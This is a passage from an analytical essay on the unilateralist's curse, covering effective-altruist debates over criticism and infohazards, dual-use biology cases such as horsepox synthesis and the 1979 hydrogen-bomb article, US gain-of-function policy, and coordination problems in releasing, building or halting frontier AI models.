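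MacAskill also thought the community was managing the risk of harm pretty well. Much of the new money he was discussing belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed six months later. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud that December. The collapse did great damage to the movement, but it is not an example of the unilateralist's curse, because fraud is not an honest misjudgment of the common good. A norm that relies on goodwill could not have prevented it.

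Davis (2020) applies the point about vetoes to censorship in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. A heckler's veto is normally the power to silence a speaker by causing enough disruption. Davis observes that a reviewer who blocks a post the other reviewers think is fine is acting unilaterally, just like an author who publishes something the rest of a forum considers dangerous. People who invoke the curse to justify censorship therefore can't assume that blocking is the safe choice.

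One reply to Davis was that reviewers could take a vote. Davis suggested that a forum's voting system might be enough if the penalty for a downvoted post is sufficient to prevent the harm. A commenter added that people learn from the scores on one another's posts. Voting works for small, correctable mistakes, but it doesn't help someone whose home address has already appeared online. Readers may also miss a danger that an expert would see, and an expert who explains it may spread the dangerous information further or look like a heckler.

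The commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* who proposed the slogan "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" draws on the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. When forecasters who don't usually agree reach the same conclusion, a group can be more confident in it than any of them is individually. If three people independently become 75 per cent sure of a claim that started at 50 per cent, their combined evidence makes it about 96 per cent likely. If all three got their opinion from the same blog post, the claim is still only 75 per cent likely. A community that discourages unusual opinions loses some of this independent evidence, and may not notice because its members will seem to agree more.

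The slogan is harder to follow when speaking is itself the action. A critic who publishes an argument is thinking aloud, but may also be spreading dangerous information or damaging an institution that people rely on.

### When to make digital minds political

The essay on digital minds applies the norm to a field that is still small. Advocates for AI systems that may deserve moral consideration could start an AI rights movement, make the subject a regular issue in national politics, press governments for laws, or pick fights with people who are indifferent to it. Any organization could attempt these things alone, but acting too early could provoke a backlash that makes later efforts harder.

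*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends that an organization ask whether others have had the same idea and, if so, why they haven't acted on it. It also recommends deciding jointly with other organizations if possible. According to the essay, the field is fairly well coordinated now but will probably become less so as it grows.

Its most useful addition is that an organization deciding when to start a campaign should ask what being the first to start would imply. The earlier it starts, the more likely it is to be far ahead of the others because it misjudged the timing. Suppose ten organizations independently estimate the best year to start, with a standard error of two years, and each plans to start in the year it estimates. The first will on average start about three years too early. If all ten waited three years longer than planned, the first would on average start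 on time.

That correction assumes that only these organizations can start the campaign. A politician or an AI company could make the subject political at any time for reasons of their own, and the advocates would have spent those years waiting while others shaped the debate. The mistreatment they want to prevent could also happen while they wait. Advocates have reason to start a public campaign later than they first thought best, but they could use the time to prepare in case someone else starts one first.

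Organizations that still disagree after talking can bargain. The essay imagines one that wants to start a rights movement and another that wants to lobby Congress, each believing that the other's plan would interfere with its own. Both would prefer quiet technical work to running the two campaigns at once, so they can agree to do the technical work instead. This is easier than asking one of them to defer, because neither has to concede that its judgment was wrong.

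### Who has to ask permission

Sempere (2024), in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, complains that the movement's leaders apply the norm to ordinary members but not to themselves. A member who wants to do something risky has to beware of the curse and "build consensus". Meanwhile Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $30 million to OpenAI. Sempere estimates that the foundation directed about 90 per cent of the movement's funding.

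A commenter replied that the charge of hypocrisy misunderstands the argument. If a thousand people each have a button that would eliminate all mosquitoes, anyone tempted to press theirs should ask why the other 999 haven't. If only one person has a button, there are no other people's decisions to learn from. Moskovitz may have been the only billionaire approaching philanthropy in this way at the time, whereas many people could start a new campaign group.

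The reply is right about the model, but it makes the norm look worse as a way of distributing power. Under the norm, people who can do only what many others could also do must be the most cautious, while anyone rich enough to have no equals is exempt. Someone who alone has the power to act can also be wrong, and would do better to pool estimates with others first. The reply also doesn't address the complaint that one donor made a decision affecting everybody without asking them.

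Funding also affects whose objections count. When most organizations depend on one foundation, it can end a project by objecting, whatever the median view is, and may not hear an applicant's objections to its own plans. Sempere says he didn't feel particularly heard when he disagreed with the foundation's strategy, and couldn't tell how members were supposed to get its attention.

The clearest documented attempt to use the norm to oppose criticism comes from LessWrong, a discussion site popular with effective altruists. A post there in early 2020, *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*, argued that the main US public health agency had repeatedly given advice that contradicted a good deal of evidence. Commenter David Manheim objected that the post contained errors and could lead people to ignore the agency during an epidemic. He also called it a plain case of the unilateralist's curse, because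 the authors had recognized the risk and published without first discussing it with others.

In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*, Pace (2020), an administrator of the site, explained why he would not delete a post criticizing a public body. He would take down a design for a pathogen that could kill 1 per cent of the population, but he thought criticism of a public body was different because people can't come to trust institutions that nobody may criticize. He also saw no sign that 95 per cent of people thought publishing the post was harmful and 5 per cent thought it was good.

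Someone asked Manheim whether he had considered that his objection might do harm too, by leading people to trust the agency when they shouldn't. He had discussed the general issues with others but had not had that particular criticism vetted. He later said that three people in the field had confirmed his judgment but didn't want to be involved. They may well have been right, but the authors couldn't question unnamed experts, and readers couldn't tell how many others would have disagreed.

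In *Democratising Risk*, a post about how the movement treats its critics, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer asks effective altruists to "stop classifying everything as info hazards" and to give members bottom-up control over funding. She and her co-author, Luke Kemp, had shown a critical paper to people in the movement. Many engaged with it carefully, while others accused them of lacking rigour and having bad intentions. These accusations are evidence of hostility to critics, but they don't depend on the unilateralist's curse.

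There appears to be no documented case of effective altruists silencing a critic by invoking the curse. The LessWrong post stayed up, and neither Sempere nor MacAskill names a project the norm stopped. Public records would probably miss most such cases, though. Someone who drops an article after a private warning from a funder or a respected colleague has little reason to announce it, and may believe the warning was right.

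## Research that could be misused

Publishing dangerous information fits the model of the unilateralist's curse better than most of the decisions effective altruists argue about, because it can't be undone, whereas a funder who regrets a grant can at least stop paying. When several people know how to make something dangerous, any one of them can tell the world, and the information is just as useful to readers whoever publishes it.

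Much of the discussion concerns *dual-use research*, whose results people could use both for good and for serious harm. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that biosecurity still concentrates on dangerous materials, such as virus samples, although information is increasingly the bigger worry. An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from spreading true information.

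One of their cases is a 2001 paper by Australian researchers who were looking for a way to control mice. It described a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Some people feared that a similar change to smallpox would make its vaccine ineffective. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise make such a virus without realizing the danger. Lewis, Millett and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who threw away their virus stocks after a surprising result and never published it. If the stories are true, a scientist with an alarming discovery cannot know how many people have already made it and kept quiet. She may well think she is the first and set her threshold for publishing too low.

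### The hydrogen bomb

In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* published an explanation of the hydrogen bomb's design. According to Bostrom and colleagues, its staff believed that secrecy was undemocratic because it let a security elite settle nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training and no access to classified documents, spent six months piecing the design together. He said he wanted ordinary citizens to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons. Erwin Knoll, the editor, told a federal court that the country's security lay in "open, honest, and informed public debate".

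The magazine staff's argument has some force, because citizens can hardly judge a policy if the government hides what it involves. But an elected Congress had passed the law that made bomb designs secret, and nobody had elected the staff, whose magazine had about 40,000 readers. Both sides claimed to act for the public without having asked it about this particular disclosure.

The government sued, and in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren of the United States District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily banned the magazine from publishing the technical parts of its article. He found no plausible reason why people needed those details to debate nuclear policy (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979).

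Warren also saw a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly letting it publish could help cause a nuclear war, which would be irreversible. This disparity is a sound reason to demand more confidence before an irreversible step, although it would justify a great deal of censorship if judges applied it to every remote danger. He answered the objection that other countries would get the bomb eventually by saying that a delay can itself be important. Only five had built one in the 26 years since the first American test. He was less sure of himself than the ruling might suggest, and remarked that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" held opposite views on the case.

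The ban kept the magazine from publishing, but the information came out anyway. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator about what he had worked out from public sources and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter in September. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. The lawsuit had probably made matters worse. A group of government laboratory scientists complained that officials' sworn statements had in effect confirmed Morland's design.

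As with the Pentagon Papers, a court could restrain one publisher while others remained free to act. Daniel Ellsberg, however, told Morland that he thought weapon designs should stay secret. Morland later credited his article with contributing to a wave of anti-nuclear activism, but he was not a neutral judge. Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to tell whether publication was a mistake.

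The Federation of American Scientists urged the two sides to settle out of court and warned that the same conflict could arise over other technologies. It gave the example of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, and suggested that such research might one day reveal a means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

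### Horsepox

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, and hardly anyone is now vaccinated against it. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus.

In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta in Canada, synthesized horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus that does not make people ill. Tonix, an American pharmaceutical company, paid for the work, which it hoped would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans described the work at a WHO meeting that November, and a news report in *Science* made it widely known in July 2017. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. Noyce and Evans accept that a method for making horsepox could also be used to make smallpox.

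A month later Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. (Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, is not the Lewis who ran the experiments on unilateral decisions.) He imagined 100 scientists who would each synthesize horsepox only if they thought it good for humankind. If it is in fact a bad idea and each scientist has a 99 per cent chance of seeing that, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them goes ahead.

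Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, used this argument to criticize American policy, which at the time left such decisions mainly to individual researchers. Special review applied only to government-funded work on certain listed pathogens. Horsepox was not on the list, and the work on it was privately funded. Lentzos wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that scientists, funders and publishers would have to show that research was not dangerous. This would restrain the boldest laboratory, but if officials took it literally, almost no research on infectious disease could meet the standard. The model justifies raising the threshold, but not putting it out of reach.

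Inglesby (2018), who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposed a less strict rule in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*. He argued that scientists should pursue experiments that might create a pandemic risk only if the benefit is clear, and only with special review and much more openness. He did not count showing that something dangerous is possible as a benefit, because people could use that reason to justify creating almost any new risk.

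Inglesby also thought that earlier consultation might have made the synthesis unnecessary. Evans sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but the committee learned of the work only after he had finished it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later said it would have shared its own horsepox sample. Lentzos adds that the CDC would not let the team use the sample commercially. Consultation could therefore have met the scientific need without giving the company a product it could sell.

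In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) replied that skilled scientists did not need their paper to make smallpox, and that people without advanced training and good facilities could not make it even with the paper. They pointed to possible benefits for vaccines and cancer treatment, and to the approvals they had obtained. They argued that governments should control dangerous products rather than the underlying technology. Canada, for example, already makes it a crime to possess the smallpox virus.

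Their first point leaves out people between those two groups, who have some skill and would save time by following a published account. Warren had a similar worry in 1979, that a medium-sized country could use one to skip dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb. Experts disagree about how much the horsepox paper would help. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, said it contained things he would not have known how to do. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, thought the experiment demonstrated an ability that people already assumed scientists had.

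Noyce and Evans also overstated their case when they wrote that attempts to oppose technological advances have always failed. Scientists have several times agreed to delay a line of research, and a delay can give others time to prepare. Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found a weak scientific basis for the vaccine and an even weaker business case. If he is right, the benefits were too small to justify even a modest risk.

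### How well horsepox fits the model

Lewis is right about the structure of the case. Many laboratories could probably have made horsepox, one did, and the rest had no means of stopping it. The same thing then happened with the journals, where two rejected the paper but could not prevent a third from accepting it.

It is less clear that the other laboratories held back because they saw a danger. Most had no company paying for a horsepox vaccine and may never have thought of making one. Their inaction was therefore poor evidence against the idea, and a careful scientist in Evans's position could have learned more by asking the WHO committee beforehand.

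Evans and Noyce may have been entirely sincere, but their sponsor, Tonix, stood to profit, which also complicates the assumption that everyone involved was pursuing the common good. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, reports that Tonix announced the synthesis of another relative of smallpox in January 2020 and that nobody seemed to notice. Because Tonix took a similar step twice, its actions look more like a business plan than an unlucky error of judgment.

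Evans did not defy the authorities. His university's biosafety officers approved the work, the team obtained a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at the team's request. A committee at the publisher then decided that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. If all these people had independently asked whether the work would make the world better off, they would have made a fairly cautious group decision.

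Biosafety officers mainly ask whether a virus could escape and infect someone, but Inglesby points out that the main danger lay in the information. Evans told the WHO that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of what he was doing. Several approvals on laboratory safety cannot make up for the lack of a proper answer on whether to spread the method. The publisher's committee did consider that question, but only after the team had done the work and announced it.

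The two sides seem to disagree about how to weigh harms as well as about facts. They set out their arguments in the same journal in October 2018 and remained far apart. Noyce and Evans stress the people who die of malaria and cancer, while Inglesby stresses a small chance of global catastrophe. Pooling their evidence would not settle which concern should count for more.

The horsepox paper's critics also had to decide what to disclose. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, observes that press coverage spelled out what the paper implied, and so spread the hazard efficiently. Anyone who wanted a public debate about the paper had to explain why it was dangerous. Like Evans when he published, each critic could start that debate alone.

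### Whether scientists may leave the consequences to others

These criticisms assume that scientists ought to consider how other people might use their results. Many scientists have denied this. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead" and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

Thomas Douglas, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the curse, examined scientific isolationism in an earlier paper, *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014). This is the view that people may make scientific decisions without morally appraising how others are likely to use the knowledge. Douglas starts by comparing knowledge with other tools. Most people think an arms manufacturer should consider what its customers will do, and so should a company selling chemicals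 that can go into illegal drugs. Knowledge is a tool too, so anyone who wants to exempt it needs a reason.

One possible reason is that knowledge is valuable in itself. Douglas answers that its uses could still matter, unless the value of knowledge outweighs everything else. If it did, governments ought to fund hospitals and schools only to the extent that this helped science.

Douglas accepts that it is hard to predict how people will use a discovery, but rejects the objection that nobody can. Misuse is more likely if a discovery offers a clear route to a weapon and some group is known to want one. Scientists also don't have to do all the predicting themselves, because a specialist agency could advise them.

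Scientists also often say that if they hold back, somebody else will soon publish the same thing. In reply, Douglas cites two research groups that made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 the leading researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. He adds that small delays can add up as later discoveries build on earlier ones, and that a scientist may have reason not to take part in collective wrongdoing even if their own contribution makes no difference.

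If somebody else would soon publish a discovery anyway, a scientist can't dismiss its harms as inevitable and still count its full benefits as a reason to publish. The main thing the scientist still stands to gain is credit for being first.

Douglas takes the idea of a division of moral labour most seriously. A defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves the court to reach a just verdict. Scientists might similarly pursue knowledge and leave its dangers to regulators, who can employ specialists and avoid repeating the same assessment in every laboratory. But this works only if the regulators do their part, and in 2014 Douglas thought they mostly did not. Ethics committees looked at how scientists treated the people they studied, but seldom considered what others might do with the findings.

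Even with good regulators, he argues, scientists should make at least a quick check when there is a clear risk of severe harm. These checks would rarely be needed, would take little effort, and might catch something serious. Dual-use dilemmas arise mainly in these cases, so isolationism does not avoid them.

His conclusion seems right, but individual responsibility cannot remove the curse. In Lewis's example, all 100 scientists conscientiously assess the uses of their work, and one of them probably still goes ahead. A scientist's own assessment does more good in addition to review than in place of it. Suppose a researcher and an independent reviewer would each wrongly approve an initiative worth −1 in 16 per cent of cases. If the initiative needs both approvals, it goes ahead less than 3 per cent of the time.

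### Journals and restricted access

When a journal screens papers for danger, its editors and the advisers they choose make the decision. Other journals and the people a misused paper could harm have no say. Several scientists and public health experts wrote to ask the publisher of *PLOS ONE* not to print the horsepox paper. The publisher replied that its own committee had reviewed the paper and that publication would go ahead. The committee never published its deliberations, so outsiders could not tell how it had weighed the objections.

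Screening by journals is also subject to the curse because, as Inglesby notes, a paper needs only one journal willing to publish it. If each journal would wrongly accept a harmful paper 16 per cent of the time, authors who try three journals in turn will get it published about 40 per cent of the time.

Telling each journal about earlier refusals would help. Suppose a journal is equally likely to receive a good paper or a harmful one, and judges either kind correctly 84 per cent of the time. If it judges a paper good after two equally reliable journals have refused it as too dangerous, its own opinion cancels out one refusal, and the remaining refusal means the paper has an 84 per cent chance of being harmful. In practice a refusal is weaker evidence than this, because journals also reject papers for being dull or badly argued.

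Editors have other reasons to lean towards publishing. Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) argued that scientific journals exist to publish and often have little security expertise. Editors also see a paper only after the work is complete, when many people may already know about it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues warn that a public row over suppressing a paper can draw attention to the dangerous part.

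Withholding information can also be a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, and the journal agreed because there was no known treatment. But the restriction also meant that fewer laboratories could look for one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The danger was much smaller than it had seemed, and the restriction had probably delayed that discovery.

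Lewis, Millett and colleagues therefore favour options between full openness and secrecy, such as checking who gets access. Microsoft researchers took this approach in October 2025, when they reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins to evade the software DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. Slashdot's *What's the Best Way to Stop AI From Designing Hazardous Proteins?* describes how they worked with industry scientists and biosecurity experts on a fix. *Science* published the paper, while a separate non-profit vets people who ask for the most sensitive data.

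This means authors don't have to choose between telling everyone and telling no one. It also gives a small organization the power to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. The botulinum case suggests that the organization should err towards giving qualified people access, since they are the ones who can find out whether the danger is real.

### Scientists who set their own terms

In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg could not rule out an outbreak of cancer, so he gave up that part of the work. According to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*, others soon continued from where he had stopped.

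One person's restraint had achieved little, so the scientists jointly paused recombinant DNA research in 1974. The pause held until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to discuss the research's safety and agreed on guidelines for resuming it. This is probably the best example of researchers overcoming the unilateralist's curse by themselves. Later groups may lack the advantages they had. The technique was new, relatively few laboratories could use it, and the pause had a definite purpose and an end in sight.

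The people who wanted to do the research also decided how safe it had to be. Critics with opposite politics have objected to this. *Another Pointless Human Gene-Editing Moratorium*, in Reason, a libertarian magazine that thinks the scientists invited needless regulation, calls the participants "a self-selected group". Genetic Literacy Project's *CRISPR regulation can't be left to scientists alone* (2015) complains that scientists discussing a newer gene-editing technique again wanted to control the terms of debate. The Asilomar organizers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting mostly considered accidents. The scientists may have dealt well with the risks they chose to discuss, but other people could reasonably have wanted a say in that choice.

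The bird flu pause had the same weakness. An American government advisory board had recommended against publishing the two papers, but they appeared in 2012. In January 2013, the researchers who had stopped the work announced that they were resuming it. The pause had given governments and health bodies a year to discuss new rules, but the decision to restart in each laboratory still depended largely on people whose careers it would help.

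Nobody has yet made mirror-image bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural organisms. In theory, they could threaten all life on Earth. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, warned in *Science* that nobody should make such bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe. They published a long technical report at the same time, which allowed others to check their reasoning.

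The warning also disclosed the idea to people who might misuse it, and warnings can backfire. Lewis, Millett and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. The 38 had a better case for speaking out than that precedent might suggest, because they thought such bacteria were at least a decade away, which gave funders time to stop the research before a malicious reader could use the idea.

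It is hard to know how much weight to give their number. People who thought the danger exaggerated, or who thought it wiser to say nothing, would not have signed, so the list shows that 38 informed people agreed but not how the whole field would have voted. Still, their decision was much less exposed to one person's error than Evans's was, and several of them were arguing against their own research interests.

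### Government review

In July 2026 the United States turned part of their advice into policy. The *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* bars federal funding for work on mirror life and other kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. In Salgado (2026), *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*, the director of the National Institutes of Health calls the policy the first explicit federal prohibition of such research.

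*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes a new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. The policy seems to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier rules applied to particular lists or to those that might cause a pandemic. It names seven kinds of research that the government will no longer fund. An independent board will replace the funding agency in assessing other projects that might fall under the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and face a five-year bar on new federal grants in the life sciences. Agencies had 120 days to issue detailed guidance.

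An independent board is better than letting each laboratory or funder judge its own projects. Its members have less to gain from approving a project, and they see many proposals, so they can learn from experience in a way that a scientist with a single alarming result cannot. An elected government also has a better claim to set limits for its citizens than a conference of biologists, though people in other countries, who did not elect it, would catch the same diseases.

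Many scientists nevertheless dislike the policy. Even some supporters of tighter regulation worry about its vague wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control, told Huxiu's source that it could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the paper on information hazards and the 2017 paper on horsepox, said the policy's purpose was to chill all research on infectious disease. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports warnings that the restrictions could leave countries less prepared for outbreaks.

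In 2025 the government suspended 40 projects as possible gain-of-function research, and the new policy keeps them suspended. According to Huxiu, about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen have stopped too.

When several bodies must approve a project, any one of them can block it. This is the spoiler case, and it gets worse as governments add reviewers. If a university, a funding agency and a national board must each approve a project, and each independently rejects a good one worth +1 in 16 per cent of cases, about 40 per cent of such projects will be blocked. Almost no harmful projects will get through. Losing that many good projects may be justified for research on mirror bacteria, where one mistake could be irreversible, but not for research on tuberculosis. For most research, one well-informed board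 would do better than three successive reviews, and governments could then apply the strictest procedure only to work that might start a pandemic.

The horsepox case shows how much the policy leaves out. The policy's ban on reviving extinct pathogens might cover horsepox, which probably no longer exists in nature, but Evans worked in Canada with private money. In *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk*, Epstein (2023) had already used Evans's experiment to argue that privately funded research needs attention. The US government plans to regulate such research through new legislation, which Congress would have to pass. Even then, a company rejected by the American board could look for a laboratory in a country with looser rules, much as authors rejected by one journal can submit their paper to another.

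## Building, releasing and halting powerful AI

Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can build the most capable AI systems. Any one of them can take a step that affects everyone, much as a single laboratory can, and the others may be unable to stop it. People who apply the unilateralist's curse to AI often fail to distinguish between deciding whether to release a system, whether to build it, and whether to halt development, though the argument applies differently to each.

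An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, so they can cut off a customer or change the model later. Others publish them. Nobody can then recall all the copies or make sure they all receive safety updates, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that users can also easily remove a published model's safeguards.

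Release is therefore the closest match to the model of Bostrom and colleagues. Anyone who holds the weights can publish them, including a disgruntled employee or a thief, and the file works equally well whoever posts it. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them online. If 1,000 people hold a file and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping it private, the chance that nobody leaks it is only 37 per cent. A developer can reduce the number of holders by guarding its weights, whereas a virologist can't stop other virologists from having the same idea.

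Building a dangerous system also takes only one developer, but the value of the initiative depends on who undertakes it, because a careful company might keep control of a system that a careless one would lose control of. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, bases his strategy on this point. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that a careful company can make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be.

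That may be true of one company, but several can believe it about themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build AI and describes a "Saviour's Trap", which arises when one side's safety research makes its system less risky than the other's. A developer that thinks it is the safer one has a public-spirited reason to finish first. If three developers each think they are the safest, at least two are wrong, and the one that most overrates its own precautions is the most likely to press ahead.

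### Why a halt is so fragile

A halt works only if every capable developer joins it. Suppose that continuing would be a mistake, and that each of five developers independently recognizes this and holds back with probability 0.8. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. If the same five took a binding majority vote, they would stop about 94 per cent of the time.

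| Chance that each developer holds back | All of 2 hold back | All of 5 hold back | All of 10 hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The opposite mistake, in which all five developers stop when they should continue, is rare. If each has a one in five chance of wrongly stopping, all five do so only about once in 3,000 cases. A halt also has to last. If each developer has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to it in any given year, the chance that all five keep to it for three years is about 46 per cent.

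Developers tend to make the same errors, though, because they hire one another's staff, read the same papers and use many of the same tests. Suppose that half the time all five rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, and otherwise they judge separately. The chance that all five hold back then rises from 33 to 56 per cent, but a majority vote is right 87 per cent of the time instead of 94.

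### GPT-2 and open release

The best-known early case of a developer limiting the release of an AI model came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so it first published only a small version. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

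Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, meanwhile built his own version of the largest model and announced that he would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He didn't think GPT-2 was especially dangerous. His concern was that somebody would one day build something that was, and that researchers needed to have a habit of holding back before then. (His version also turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.)

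Leahy roughly followed the principle of conformity by asking the others and then deferring to them. But OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and within days two researchers from Brown University published a version of the largest model. They reasoned that many others could do the same and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. The later lack of serious misuse suggests that Leahy's restraint kept one copy off the internet for about two months longer than necessary. The episode is decent evidence that it is hard to keep a norm among half a dozen groups, but it is little evidence of how they would behave with a model they all thought dangerous.

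The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the long-term dangers of AI, had already adopted a stricter rule. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that much of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep results private unless someone specifically decided to publish them. MIRI worried that its ideas might help others build powerful AI sooner, and it wanted researchers to be free to pursue a thought without first working out whether it was safe to share.

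A rule like this removes the temptation to publish when the benefits seem only slightly greater than the risks, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. MIRI reported at the end of 2020 that its private research had mostly fallen short of its hopes. Outside criticism might have helped, though the ideas may have been unworkable anyway.

Since then, open release has become common. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2's successors, but Meta, DeepSeek and others published the weights of their own models, and in August 2025 OpenAI again published an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing it, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that other companies'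 open models did about as well.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, many experts now judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds given what people can already get. That is the right test for a single release, and by that test OpenAI's model probably added little. But if every developer compares its model with the most capable one already available, the boldest developer sets the baseline for the others, and each release can look harmless while the total danger keeps growing.

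Withholding a model may not delay others for long either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, and proposes basing each model's openness on how safe it has proved. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models whom withholding slows down, cites the Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. A few months can still be valuable if people use them to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a new model can find.

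### Racing without making a mistake

In the worked example, a developer holds back whenever it thinks doing so is best for everyone. But companies also want revenue, and governments want to stay ahead of their rivals, so a developer may continue even when it has judged the danger correctly.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, isolates self-interest by modelling labs that make no errors at all. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Moving faster makes a catastrophe more likely, which would ruin every lab, but arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize. Gan works out how much a further month of delay must reduce the danger before slowing down pays. If the labs follow a common rule, the answer is r, the monthly rate at which they discount future gains. For one of N labs in a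 race, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The r becomes Nr because each lab counts only its own share of the harm its speed might do. The rest of the formula represents the incentive to win the prize.

With Gan's figures, three labs following a common rule would accept another month of delay if it cut the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 per cent. (Accumulated hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small.) A racing lab would accept the delay only if the cut were at least 8.3 per cent. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. Under the common rule, this takes 69 months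 and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The numbers are therefore not forecasts. If the risk from racing is 25 per cent instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. The model does show that labs can race dangerously without anyone making an error. Adding a lab makes the race worse, just as adding an actor makes the curse worse, but it does so by increasing competition rather than by adding another source of mistakes.

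One of Gan's results weakens the case for secrecy. If every lab published its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and Gan's calculation omits foreign rivals. Still, the result means that openness could remove some of the labs' reason to hurry, even though it also makes a single dangerous release easier.

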